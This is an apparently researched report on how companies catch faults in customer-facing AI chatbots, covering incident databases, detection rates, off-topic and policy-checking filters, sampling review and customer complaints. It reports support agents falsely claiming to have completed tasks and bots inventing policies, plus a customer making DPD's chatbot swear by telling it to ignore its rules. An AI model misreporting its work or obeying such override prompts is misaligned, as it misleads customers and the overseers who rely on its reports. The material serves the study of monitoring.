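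The comparison is partly circular. The program used both keywords and how the incident came to light to classify whether a company had met the monitoring requirement. So an incident that internal monitoring had detected was likely to count as compliant for that reason alone.

The percentages mean that there was some evidence of monitoring in 21 of the 24 incidents found internally and about 24 of the 456 found by outsiders. Outsiders therefore found just over half of the roughly 45 incidents with evidence of monitoring, so having a monitor evidently did not guarantee that the company would notice a fault first.

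The other 435 companies or agencies may still have had monitoring. A journalist writing about a chatbot's bad advice has little reason to describe how the company monitors it, and a keyword search can find only what the journalist wrote. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that missing documentation may reflect a real failure or a gap in reporting, and they recommend that experts check the automated coding for accuracy.

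#### How many systems their owners withdrew

Mumtaz and colleagues found evidence of a recall, suspension or removal in 276 of the 480 incidents (57.5%). They describe these actions as largely reactive, typically following harm and outside pressure. The episodes at the Chevrolet dealership and NEDA fit this pattern.

This evidence is weaker than its size suggests. Mumtaz and colleagues give no number for "largely", and keywords alone cannot show why a company acted. A report might contain the word "suspended" because a company switched off its chatbot, a critic demanded that it do so, or an employee lost their job over the incident.

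Another of their figures casts doubt on the keywords. They searched for words about remediation or correction to judge whether a company had responded to a risk, and report that 92.7% of incidents lacked a response plan. Taken together, the two searches imply that withdrawal was almost eight times as common as repair, but in the cases described earlier, companies patched their agents about as often as they paused them. The searches probably missed many repairs or counted some withdrawals that never happened.

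Withdrawals are also more likely than repairs to be recorded, because journalists seldom hear about edits to a chatbot's instructions.

### How quiet repairs distort the count

An incident database can include only what its editors hear about. The OECD's system searches reputable news media, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), and the AI Incident Database encourages the public to submit reports by ranking contributors on a leaderboard. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that companies' own records usually stay private. If an employee finds a wrong answer and corrects it within hours, neither database is likely to include it.

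Even public incidents are easy to miss. Wang and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in their titles from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, the AIAAIC repository. They found 30 different incidents, but only six were in both.

The resulting selection effect can be calculated. Let *p* be the true share of faults that a company's own staff or monitors find first. Let *a* be the chance that one of these becomes public, and *b* the chance that a fault found by an outsider does. Out of every 100 faults, the company finds 100*p*, and 100*pa* of those reach the public record. Outsiders find 100(1 − *p*), and 100(1 − *p*)*b* of those reach it. The internal share of the recorded incidents is therefore:

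*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose that companies find 80% of faults themselves, and that 1% of these are recorded in a public database, compared with 20% of the faults that outsiders find. Out of 1,000 faults, companies find 800, of which eight are recorded, and outsiders find 200, of which 40 are recorded. Companies therefore account for 17% of the 48 recorded incidents, even though they find 80% of all faults.

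To bring the recorded share down to the 5% that Mumtaz and colleagues found, the difference in publicity would have to be greater. At 5%, there are 19 external discoveries in the record for each internal one. If companies really find four faults for every one found by outsiders, *b* must be 19 × 4 = 76 times *a*. The same calculation for other values of *p* gives:

| True share of faults found internally | How many times likelier outsiders' discoveries must be to become public, for a recorded share of 5% |
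|---|---|
| **5%** | 1 |
| **20%** | 4.75 |
| **50%** | 19 |
| **80%** | 76 |
| **90%** | 171 |

Nobody has measured *a* or *b* for AI faults, so the 5% figure is compatible with every row. The ratio would be 76, for example, if one in 100 faults found by customers became public and one in 7,600 found by staff did. The gap could be that large because customers may enjoy posting absurd answers, while a company gains little by announcing one it catches.

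Cloud computing offers some evidence that companies don't announce all their failures. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) compared the failures that cloud providers listed on their own status pages with those that users reported elsewhere. Some major failures appeared in both, including two of the four that Amazon's cloud service listed, but there was little overlap when minor failures were included. Cloud providers rarely report every failure even though they have a public page for doing so, and most companies with a chatbot have no such page.

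#### What the selection effect excuses

Because of this selection effect, the 480 incidents do not show that companies detect only 5% of their AI faults. A company that caught nearly all its faults could still look negligent in a public database. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that the database probably underrepresents incidents that companies find and resolve internally. They add that 24 internal cases is a small number, and that organizations with good monitoring may also be better run in other ways.

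Unrecorded successes elsewhere don't excuse the failures in the record. Except for any that staff noticed first, the 456 incidents reached people outside the company before the company found them. In the example above, a company that finds 80% of its faults internally still leaves its customers to find 200. The formula also gives no reason to think that the true share is 80%. A company could support a claim like that by publishing its own count of faults and who found each one, but few companies have to report anything. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that by May 2026 only the EU, California and New York had passed laws requiring reports of AI incidents. The EU's rules cover high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, and the two states' laws cover only a handful of leading developers, so a shop's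 chatbot would probably fall outside all of them.

The formula also leaves out faults that nobody finds. If another 1,000 faults in the example went unnoticed, the company would have caught only 40% of all faults (800 of 2,000), but the formula would still give 80%. Wang and colleagues put 152 of their 695 agent incidents in a category for errors that went unnoticed until they had affected someone or something else. In one, the consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government an A$440,000 report with fabricated references, which an academic outside the firm spotted after publication. If no reader had known the subject, the error might never have been recorded as an incident.

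The number of unrecorded incidents can be very large. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that in about 4 million conversations in 2025, chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in people in the United States who had raised the subject. They applied OpenAI's published rates to other companies' chatbots, so the estimate could be far off. After removing duplicates and general articles, they found three individual cases for that year in the OECD's database. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, the database contains fewer than one in 100,000 of these conversations, mostly those that ended in physical harm.

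Mengesha and colleagues warn against treating a raw count as a measure of danger. The count rises when people report more incidents, when more people use AI, or when AI causes more harm per use, and readers cannot tell which has happened from the total alone. For example, recorded chatbot failures could jump simply because more shops have chatbots.

### Rates from fields with better records

Some organizations record faults whether or not the public hears about them. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, analyzed records in Microsoft's internal incident system from June 2020 to February 2024. The system contained hundreds of thousands of incidents in services built on generative AI, such as the one that gives other companies access to OpenAI's models.

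Automated monitors detected 61.7% of these incidents, and people reported the other 38.3%. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%. The 38.3% and 13.7% include reports from Microsoft's engineers as well as its customers, so each is an upper limit on the share that customers found first.

If 61.7% of all incidents of the kind Mumtaz and colleagues studied were discovered internally, those discovered by outsiders would have to be about 31 times as likely to become public for the internal share of recorded incidents to fall to 5%. The two studies cover different systems, but the calculation illustrates how a company with fairly good detection could still do badly in a public count.

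Chen and colleagues offer several reasons why monitors did worse on generative AI services. Nearly half of these services were still in development or preview. Many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other services. The monitors were also less varied, with about 26 different monitors for every 100 monitor-reported incidents, compared with 74 elsewhere, and they raised more false alarms (11.0% compared with 3.8%).

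The 38.3% figure may be too optimistic for a customer-facing agent. Most of the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues examined in detail involved slow or failing services, or trouble getting a model running, which ordinary monitoring can detect. Only 14.5% involved bad output from a system that had reported no error. Chen and colleagues write that users often identified these incidents, but do not give a separate percentage. If users found most of them, the share for wrong answers would be well above 38.3%.

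Microsoft's engineers also used a different mix of remedies from those in the public record. They resolved 15.2% of the serious generative AI incidents with a rollback and 7.6% by adding or disabling features, whereas 57.5% of public incidents ended in some kind of withdrawal. Business customers that depend on a cloud service would not welcome a shutdown, so engineers have good reason to prefer a narrower fix.

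*How to Fight Production Incidents?* (2022) examined 152 serious incidents in a conventional cloud service with hundreds of millions of users. Monitors missed roughly 10% of them, which users then reported through support tickets, according to *Incident Monitoring in Production*, a summary of the study by the software vendor Hud. Hud's article opens by claiming that users discover most incidents, which contradicts the figure it reports.

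Records of who first noticed a problem go back further in computer security than in AI. The security firm Mandiant investigates break-ins for other organizations. According to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of its 2025 investigations, up from 43% a year earlier. In the rest, they heard from another organization (34%) or from the attackers (14%).

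| Record | What it counts | Share found by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| **Mumtaz and colleagues** | AI incidents that became public | 95% |
| **Mandiant** | Break-ins that the firm investigated in 2025 | 48%, including 14% announced by attackers |
| **Chen and colleagues**, generative AI | Incidents in Microsoft's internal system | At most 38.3% |
| **Chen and colleagues**, other services | Incidents in Microsoft's internal system | At most 13.7% |
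| ***How to Fight Production Incidents?*** | Serious incidents in one large cloud service | About 10% |

None of the fuller records comes close to 95%, so a good part of the gap is probably a selection effect. The comparison is too rough to estimate how much.

Chatbot failures differ from intrusions and cloud outages. An intruder hides from the victim, and a ransomware gang eventually has to announce itself to get paid, which is why attackers were the first to tell the victim in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases. A chatbot neither hides its failures nor announces them. Most wrong answers also leave no errors in the log, unlike a cloud outage.

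The organizations differ too. Microsoft has engineers on call and monitoring that it has developed over many years, while the Chevrolet dealership depended on a supplier's traffic alert. Chen and colleagues caution that even other cloud providers may not resemble Microsoft. Mandiant's clients are organizations that called in specialists, so its figures leave out intrusions that companies handled alone or never discovered. EU law requires organizations to notify the authorities of personal data breaches within 72 hours, which gives them a reason to keep records, but there is no similar deadline when a chatbot invents a refund policy.

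### Missing checks and impossible ones

A customer may be the first to find a fault that the company could not have found sooner. Bajaj separates faults that an additional check could have detected from those that no available check would reveal.

Bajaj uses the term "evaluation blindness" for cases where a system is failing but all of the company's measurements are within their normal ranges. If the company keeps the same measurements, it might never get an alert. It will learn of the fault only if someone adds a measurement, reads the output, or suffers harm that becomes visible elsewhere.

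Bajaj then imagines a larger set, *M*\*, of every measurement that the company could have made from the information its system produces. If some measurement in *M*\* would have revealed the fault, Bajaj calls the blindness incidental, and the company can correct it by adding a monitor. If none would have, the blindness is structural, and correcting it requires a different kind of information, such as the judgment of human reviewers.

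A missing check can be very simple. Bajaj gives the example of a company that could have set up a filter for personal data in a model's output but never did. DPD could similarly have searched its chatbot's replies for swear words.

The example of an impossible check is less convincing. A widely used software library for training AI models contained a formula error that distorted training while every progress measure looked healthy. Bajaj classifies the error as structural because nobody could have found it without comparing the code with an outside specification. But a contributor found it by making that comparison, so the check was possible for anyone who thought of it.

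Whether a check counts as impossible depends on what information a company is expected to have. Bajaj observes that nothing checked the claims of Air Canada's chatbot against a database of real policies. That check was missing if the airline had such a database, and impossible if no one had created one yet. Many companies could make such checks possible by keeping better records of their own rules.

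#### Nineteen incidents without an alert

Bajaj collected 50 incidents to find out how common such failures are. Thirty-six came from court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers, company post-mortems and news reports. The other 14 were composites Bajaj constructed from anonymized patterns in businesses, and the main result excludes them. Bajaj labeled an incident silent if no monitoring alert went off and someone discovered it through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. Nineteen of the 36 were silent.

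Bajaj's method counts a fault as silent even if an employee discovers it by reading chat logs. The 53% therefore measures how often alerts failed, not the share of faults that outsiders found. Staff may have found many of the faults themselves.

The share of silent failures varied by type. All four infrastructure failures came to light without an audit or a complaint, as one would expect, since ordinary monitoring covers such problems. Eight of the 13 safety and compliance failures, which include invented legal citations and leaks of personal data, were silent. All five failures of the evaluation process were also silent, but Bajaj defines that type as a breakdown in the system that should detect other failures, which makes silence almost certain. Without those five, 14 of 31 failures were silent, or 45%.

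Three of the groups account for 11 of the 19 failures, and Bajaj writes that most of the silent failures in them were incidental, meaning a check was possible but missing. Bajaj does not say this about the eight safety and compliance failures, the group closest to the case of a support bot giving customers false information.

With only 36 incidents, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 37% and 68%, even if they were a random selection. They are not random, because failures that reach courts and regulators tend to be serious, as Bajaj acknowledges. Some are also poorly suited to showing whether companies monitor their AI. In one, a New York lawyer filed a brief with citations that ChatGPT had made up, and the check that failed was the lawyer's own reading. Another involves the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which dates from 1999.

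Bajaj also labeled all the incidents alone. A second engineer independently sorted 20 of them by type of failure and agreed with Bajaj on all 20, but did not judge whether the failures had been silent. Bajaj based the "silent" label largely on public documents, and a company facing a lawsuit may prefer not to mention an alert that its staff ignored.

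## Tests and calculations: could internal monitoring have caught these faults

Simple checks would probably have caught the DPD chatbot's swearing and the Chevrolet chatbot's Python program before anyone posted a screenshot. Cursor's false policy would have been harder to catch because it looked like an ordinary answer. None of the three companies has said what checks it ran on its agent's replies, so these are estimates of whether checks that were practical at the time, or close to it, would have raised an alert before the public did.

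### DPD: test prompts and a swearing filter

DPD blamed the swearing on an update. If that is right, the company could have caught the fault by running the same test prompts after every update, before customers used the new version. The prompts would have needed to include rude and manipulative requests as well as questions about parcels, because Beauchamp got the chatbot to swear by telling it to ignore its rules. DPD could have predicted such requests in January 2024, a month after the Chevrolet pranks.

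A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one attempt per prompt is not enough. Suppose the updated chatbot would swear in 20% of its replies to a certain prompt. One attempt would have a 20% chance of revealing the fault, and ten attempts would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10). Trying a hundred prompts ten times each produces 1,000 replies, which a program can search for swear words in seconds. Most of the work for staff would be writing the prompts, which would take perhaps a day or two, and reading the replies that need human judgment.

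A chatbot can pass such tests and still fail with customers. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested AI models as chatbots for 30 fictional companies. In a comparison of five models, the models mishandled 2% to 4% of questions that involved one company rule, but 16% to 49% when the same rules applied together in one request. For example, if a customer with diabetes asks about a lunch product, the chatbot may have to give nutrition facts while withholding medical advice. Tests that cover each rule separately would miss most of these errors.

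DPD could also have run a program that compared each live reply with a list of swear words, held back any match and alerted someone. This costs almost nothing to run, and it would have stopped the swearing even if the update was not to blame. But it can raise false alarms. A filter that matches strings of letters instead of whole words would flag the place name Scunthorpe, which contains a swear word, and something similar may explain why Virgin Money's chatbot told off a customer for typing the bank's name. Filters can also break, and in 3.8% of the serious generative AI incidents that Chen and colleagues examined at Microsoft, the main symptom was a content filter that let harmful text through or blocked acceptable text.

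A word list would have missed some of what embarrassed DPD, since a chatbot can call its owner the worst delivery firm in the world without swearing. It would also have missed the chatbot's failure to find the parcel or put the customer through to a person. DPD could have measured the second failure by counting customers who asked for a person and did not get one.

### The Chevrolet dealership: an off-topic filter

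An off-topic filter checks whether each message is relevant to the chatbot's job. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) describes one developed at Singapore's Government Technology Agency. In the paper's example of misuse, someone asks a healthcare policy chatbot for Python code, which closely resembles what White did at Watsonville.

Researchers had a language model write more than two million pairs of chatbot instructions and user messages, trained small classifiers on some of them to detect off-topic messages, and tested the classifiers on 17,201 others. The best one caught 99% of the off-topic messages, and 99% of the messages it flagged were off-topic. It needed about 0.03 seconds per message on a single graphics processor, so 10,000 messages would take about five minutes.

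This filter appeared 11 months after the Chevrolet episode, but cruder ones were possible in December 2023. One old method measures how close a message's meaning is to the chatbot's instructions. It caught 42% of off-topic messages in the same test, with few false alarms. Fullpath could also have had a language model classify each message before the chatbot answered it. GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024, caught 99% this way without special training, though the models available to Fullpath might have done worse.

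These results probably overstate how well the filters would work in practice. A language model wrote the test messages, and about half were off-topic, whereas most messages to a car dealership are about cars. If 100 of 10,000 messages are off-topic and the best filter wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag 99 off-topic messages and 99 legitimate ones, so half of its alerts will be false. The best filter also caught only 68% of the prompts in a separate collection of attempts to get around chatbots' safety rules.

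Even a mediocre filter would have had a good chance of flagging White's request for a Python program on the Saturday, hours before the screenshots reached X. An alert would have helped only if someone at Fullpath was working that weekend to act on it, but a filter that refused the request automatically would have left White with nothing to post.

An off-topic filter would probably have let Bakke's messages about the $1 Tahoe through, because the chatbot was meant to sell Chevrolets. Fullpath would have needed a second filter to check the chatbot's replies for prices or for phrases such as "legally binding".

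Someone also has to write down what the chatbot is for. *OffTopicEval* (2025) does this for 21 invented assistants, including a bank's, which may explain how to activate a card but may not carry out transactions. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes a real system that helps scientists submit protein structures to a public database. Before answering each message, the system screens it with one short call to a language model, which lets through questions about structural biology and ordinary greetings but blocks sales pitches and job applications.

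### Cursor: comparing claims with written policies

The email stating Cursor's false policy contained no rude words and answered a question that was clearly about Cursor. To catch the error, a program would have had to pick out the claim that each subscription covered one device, look for it in the company's written policies, and hold the email if it found no match. That assumes Cursor had a written policy, which is uncertain because replies on its own forum described the limit so differently.

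Liu and colleagues measured how well language models make such comparisons, using 200 chatbot replies that people had already judged, 115 of them as wrong. In one version of the test, Gemini 3 Flash received a short note for each question listing what a good reply had to include and avoid. It caught 69.6% of the wrong replies and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the good ones. When it received the company's whole list of policies instead, it caught 26.1% of the wrong replies.

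A live support bot is closer to the second version, because nobody has prepared a note for a question a customer has just asked. Cursor's case was simpler than the test questions, which all involved several rules at once, so a checker might have done better than 26% there. But the models in this test are newer than any Cursor could have used in April 2025.

Liu and colleagues also had people check 1,000 real replies from an unnamed company's chatbots, and 174 were wrong. The last two columns of the table show estimates of what each checker would have flagged among those 1,000 if it had performed as it did in the test.

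| Checker | Wrong replies caught | Good replies wrongly flagged | Correct alerts per 1,000 replies | False alarms per 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash, whole policy list** | 26.1% | 2.4% | 45 | 19 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash, note for each question** | 69.6% | 4.7% | 121 | 39 |
| **Claude Opus 4.7, note** | 72.2% | 2.4% | 126 | 19 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2, note** | 83.5% | 22.4% | 145 | 185 |
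| **Gemini 3.1 Pro, note** | 86.1% | 11.8% | 150 | 97 |
| **GPT-5.5, note** | 100% | 44.7% | 174 | 369 |

GPT-5.5 caught every wrong reply, but staff would have had to reread more than half of all replies. Claude Opus 4.7 would have given them far less to reread but missed 48 wrong replies. The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. A bank might accept many false alarms to catch errors about loan terms, but a retailer would probably not do so to catch errors about opening hours.

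*HalluDetect* (2025), which used models closer to those of Cursor's time, found a similar trade-off with a chatbot that discussed legal problems. One version of its checker caught 81% of the chatbot's invented statements, and 55% of its alerts were correct. Two ready-made checkers caught 97% and 98%, but only about 30% of their alerts were correct, because they flagged suggestions and common-sense remarks as inventions. AI providers usually charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and the new checker used about 2.5 times as many tokens as the chatbot itself.

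### Cursor: counting tickets

Cursor could also have found the problem by counting support emails about logouts. Suppose it normally received one such email an hour and set an alarm to go off at five in an hour. If emails arrive independently, chance alone would trigger the alarm about once every 11 days. If the bug raised the average to eight an hour, the alarm would have a 90% chance of going off in the first hour. Cursor has not published the real numbers, but counting works best when a fault affects many people at once, as this one did.

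The count would have had to include emails that Sam, the bot, had already answered. Sam replied quickly, so a company that counted only unanswered emails would have seen no backlog. The alarm would have pointed to the bug, not the false policy, but anyone who opened the emails to investigate would have seen what Sam was telling people.

*Can User Feedback Help Issue Detection?* (2025) examined feedback at an online service with about a billion users and found that counting reports could not identify every severe problem. Much of the feedback did not report a problem, and a false answer that reached four customers would go unnoticed among such messages.

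Some systems look for patterns in what customers write. *Uncovering Customer Issues through Topological Natural Language Analysis* (2024) describes one that compares customers' conversations with support staff from month to month, which is too slow for a fault that spreads within hours. It can still find problems that are missing from the public record, since about 40% of the new issues it identified were not being discussed that month in the Amazon device forum that the researchers checked. *TickIt* (2025) describes a faster system, in which a language model reads support tickets about cloud services and passes urgent ones to engineers. The average repair time for tickets it escalated was 39% shorter than for those escalated by people, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

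### Reading a sample of chats

A company can also pay someone to read its agent's conversations. This doesn't require predicting what will go wrong, but a person can read only a small share of the conversations.

Let *f* be the share of chats that a reviewer reads, chosen at random, and let *k* be the number of bad ones. The reviewer has a chance of 1 − *f* of missing any particular bad chat. If each chat is equally likely to be in the sample, independently of the others, the chance of missing all of them is (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance of reading at least one is therefore:

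1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

At *f* = 2%, this gives a 2% chance of sampling a single bad chat and a 45% chance of sampling at least one of 30. The chance of sampling at least one reaches 50% with 35 bad chats and 95% with 149. If an agent handles 1,000 chats a day and each takes three minutes to read, reviewing a 2% sample takes an hour a day. A 10% sample takes five hours and has a 96% chance of including at least one of 30 bad chats, but only a 10% chance of including a single bad chat.

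Random review would therefore almost certainly have missed White's first exchange with the Chevrolet chatbot and Beauchamp's exchange with the DPD chatbot. Even if it had caught them, it might have been too late, since reviewers often read chats from the day before. Random review suits faults that continue unnoticed for weeks, such as a wrong refund policy that the chatbot repeats to everyone who asks.

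A reviewer can read a bad chat and miss the fault. If that happens half the time, the chance that reviewing a 2% sample of chats will catch at least one of 30 bad ones falls from 45% to 26%. Cursor's unclear device rule would have made reviewers more likely to miss the fault.

#### Choosing which chats to read

Targeted review makes each bad chat more likely to be selected than random sampling does, without increasing the amount of reading. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested this on simulated customer-service conversations, some of which ended with the agent falsely claiming to have completed a task. A small classifier, trained on the words in such conversations, chose 10% of them for review. These contained 72% of the false claims, whereas a random 10% would contain about 10%. Half of the flagged conversations contained a false claim, compared with about one in 14 in a random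 sample.

If a classifier has a 72% chance of selecting each bad chat, a company would review at least one of two bad chats 92% of the time, compared with 19% for a random sample of the same size. The 92% is optimistic because two chats with the same fault tend to use the same words, so a classifier that misses one will often miss the other.

The same experiment also tested language models as judges, and they were worse than the classifier at telling false claims from real successes. Given one of each, the classifier rated the false claim as riskier about 83% of the time on tasks it had not seen in training, while no judge did so more than 64% of the time. When flagging 10% of conversations, the best judge found 13% of the false claims, but comparing this figure with the classifier's is unfair to the judge. The published figures imply that about 45% of the conversations the judge read contained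 a false claim, compared with 7% for the classifier, so even a perfect judge flagging a tenth of them would have found at most 22% of the false claims.

The judges tended to take a confident closing message as proof that the agent had finished the job. Liu and colleagues' judges had an easier task because everything they needed was in the reply and the note, not in a database.

The classifier did much worse when it was trained on airline conversations and applied to retail ones, or the reverse. It needed 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind to recover most of the loss. It also finds only the type of fault in its training examples, so a company needs some random review to look for faults that nobody has thought of. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes teams in which a language model scores its confidence in each reply, and experts read the low-scoring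 replies and a random sample of the rest.

### Failures that users don't mention

A company that relies on complaints and ratings will miss any failure that its customers do not notice or do not report. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to measure how common such failures are.

Potts and Sudhof took a random sample of 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The users got free access in exchange for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Potts and Sudhof left out sexually explicit conversations and attempts to break the chatbot's rules, so most of the faults they studied were unprovoked.

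Three AI models first tagged each conversation for 63 signals, such as a user correcting the AI or the AI contradicting itself. Claude Opus 4.6 then decided whether the exchange had failed by reading a summary of the tags, without seeing the conversation. A failure counted as visible if the user reacted to it, such as by complaining or repeating the request, and as invisible if the user gave no sign of a problem.

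By this method, 62,557 of the conversations, or 63%, contained a failure. Of those, 79% had only invisible failures, 12% had only visible ones, and 9% had both. A monitor that looked for complaints and corrections therefore could not have detected about four in five of the failed conversations.

That proportion probably overestimates how many failures would be invisible in customer service. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message. The most common invisible failure was what Potts and Sudhof call a walkaway, where the user leaves without a resolution and without complaining. Some of these people had surely given up, but others may have had what they wanted. When the user sent more than one message, 50% of failures were invisible. That figure is a better guide to support chats, where customers often have to answer questions about their order.

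The 63% failure rate is also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of labels in a sample of 10,000 conversations, but they could both be wrong. The study does not report a large comparison with human judgments. In Liu and colleagues' study, human reviewers found 17.4% of 1,000 company replies wrong, although those chatbots had narrower tasks.

Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the one-message requests to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10%, which is good evidence of progress. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this was almost unavoidable because no users saw the new answers, so none could complain.

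Cursor's case closely fits one of the common types, the "confidence trap", in which the AI states something false with complete certainty and the user accepts it. The developer who wrote to Cursor believed Sam's answer, so an automated search of the support inbox for phrases such as "that's wrong" would have found nothing in that exchange.

Ratings can mislead for the same reason. A customer who receives a clear, friendly and false answer may give it a high score, much as ChatGPT's users gave good ratings to the flattering version of GPT-4o. Users were most likely to point out failures when they were writing software, probably because they could run the code and see it fail. A DPD customer can see that a parcel has not arrived, but an airline passenger cannot tell that a stated refund policy is false until the airline refuses to pay.

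### What companies say they check

Companies that run AI agents say they rely mainly on people to check the output. Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom worked on systems in live or pilot use. Of the 31 who said how they evaluated such a system, 74% used human checking, 52% used a language model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules. 39% used both a language model and human checking.

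The 74% figure is weaker evidence about customer-facing agents than it seems. Half of the systems in the survey served a company's own employees, and 40% served outside customers. Often an expert checked and approved the agent's suggestion before it took effect. Even the systems for outside customers typically assisted an expert instead of replacing one. DPD's chatbot and Cursor's support bot sent their replies straight to customers, so nobody could check them first.

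To test its update, DPD would have needed something like a fixed set of questions with expected answers. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no such set and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring of the live system. Four of the other five had built theirs from material they already had, such as logs and support tickets, which suggests that an established support department could do the same. Writing a set from scratch can be slow, and teams in regulated fields described spending months collecting and labeling examples. The teams considered the cost of running a model negligible next to that of an expert's time.

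This sample probably makes practice look better than it is. Many participants came from the researchers' own professional networks or from events for people who build agents, and the researchers set out to study successful systems. A car dealership that bought its chatbot from a vendor is unlikely to be in the sample. The survey also asked how teams evaluate their agents, which includes testing before launch, so the results don't show what share of companies check daily what their agents tell customers.

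Published research gives even less attention to what happens after launch. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues reviewed 84 papers on evaluating AI agents from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 5% measured anything over time. That figure is approximate because the review's numbers are not all consistent: technical measures appear in 96% of academic papers and 87% of industry papers, but in only 83% of papers overall.

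## Research on public complaints: whose complaints companies act on

When companies don't check what their agents tell customers, customers have to find the faults themselves. Their complaints can then be judged as a filter or reviewer would be, by which faults they reveal, how quickly, and how often they are false alarms. Most of the relevant research concerns airlines, social media platforms, carmakers and banks, so applying it to customer-facing agents takes some inference.

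### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways customers can respond when a product gets worse. They can stop buying it, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Voice includes any attempt "to change, rather than escape from, an objectionable state of affairs" (quoted in Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, 2016), such as a post on X or an appeal to a regulator.

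When customers leave, a company learns that it is losing them but not why. Suppose a shop normally loses about 300 customers a month, and its chatbot's wrong answers drive away 20 more. If customers leave independently of one another, losses would reach 320 by chance in about one month in eight, so the shop would have no reason to suspect the chatbot. It would easily notice 20 complaints about the same wrong answer.

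Many dissatisfied customers leave without complaining, and customers who believe a wrong answer have no reason to leave or complain. According to *When Social Media Delivers Customer Service* (Gunarathne, Rui and Seidmann, 2018), Hirschman's work suggests that people consider whether a complaint is likely to succeed and whether it is worth the trouble. When customers can't get past a chatbot to a person, complaining to the company looks harder and less likely to work. Posting a screenshot takes a minute and can be satisfying in itself.

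Customers also complain more in some markets than in others. The published version of *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty* (Gans and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 4 million tweets to or about US airlines. People tweeted more when service got worse, and the increase was larger where the airline operated a large share of the flights. Passengers there have fewer alternatives, but they may also expect more from complaining, since an earlier version (2017) found that airlines were more likely to reply to customers in markets they dominated.

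DPD may be in a similar position, because the shop usually chooses the courier and a person waiting for a parcel can do little except complain. Cursor's customers could switch to other products, and some said they were leaving. A company with many competitors may therefore hear fewer complaints for each customer it loses.

A discussant at a US Federal Trade Commission conference objected, in slides titled *Exits, Tweets and Loyalty* (2016), that the airline study showed that bad service leads to complaints but not that complaints improve service.

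### Which complaints airlines answered

Gunarathne and colleagues studied what happens after a customer complains, using more than 3 million tweets sent to seven major US airlines from September 2014 to May 2015. They used a program to identify complaints by their wording and kept only the first tweet of each exchange, which left 173,662 complaints.

The airlines answered 46% of them. American answered 57% and Southwest 36%. The average wait for a reply ranged from about nine minutes at JetBlue to almost four hours at Southwest.

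Gunarathne and colleagues tested whether popular customers got better treatment, using a statistical model that controlled for the airline, the day of the week, the number of complaints in the previous hour, and the content and style of the tweet. For a typical complaint, having 2.7 times as many followers raised the chance of a reply by about two percentage points. The researchers describe this as a 5.5% increase in the odds, which understates the effect because the coefficients in this type of model don't convert directly into odds.

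If a customer with 100 followers had a 46% chance of a reply, an otherwise similar customer with 10,000 would have about a 56% chance and would wait about 13% less time. The airline mattered more than the follower count, since the response rates of American and Southwest differed by 21 percentage points.

The study was observational, so customers with more followers may have differed in ways the model did not include. The program also mislabeled some other tweets as complaints. When the researchers checked 8,700 of the labeled tweets by hand, 84.5% were real complaints. The effect of follower count remained when they analyzed only those.

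Airlines were also less likely to answer complaints that named another company involved in the service, such as a wifi provider. Gunarathne and colleagues compare this to the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help when others are present. AI agents often involve several companies too. Someone complaining about the Chevrolet chatbot could have named the dealership, Fullpath, General Motors or OpenAI, and each company might have left the reply to another.

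These results can't show how airlines respond to viral posts, because almost none of the complaints spread. Nobody retweeted 95% of them, and only 1.6% got more than one retweet. Retweeted complaints were less likely to get an answer, but Gunarathne and colleagues warn against concluding that sharing a complaint makes an answer less likely. Those tweets also tended to be more provocative and to mention more people, which could have discouraged the airline's staff from replying.

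The airlines' replies often didn't solve the customer's problem. The researchers contacted 2,500 customers who had received at least two replies from an airline, and 559 answered. Only 11% said the airline had solved their problem, though 74% had received an apology. More than half felt worse after the exchange, and 20% felt better. Angry customers may have been more willing to take part, but the gap between apologies and solutions is large. The data are also more than a decade old, so the airlines may handle complaints differently now.

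### Users who test a system together

A single complaint rarely shows whether a fault is a one-off. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) studied 15 cases in which users noticed harmful behavior in a system and investigated it, often together.

One case grew out of the complaints about Zoom's virtual backgrounds. In September 2020 a Twitter user posted a picture of a Zoom call with a darker-skinned colleague. Twitter automatically cropped the preview to show only the lighter-skinned person. The user swapped the two people's positions and got the same result.

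Other people then designed their own tests. In one, a long image had the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. When someone suggested that McConnell's red tie was the reason, a user swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Others varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, or tried cartoon characters and dogs. Cursor's customers ran a similar but smaller investigation when they traced the unexplained logouts to one version of the program.

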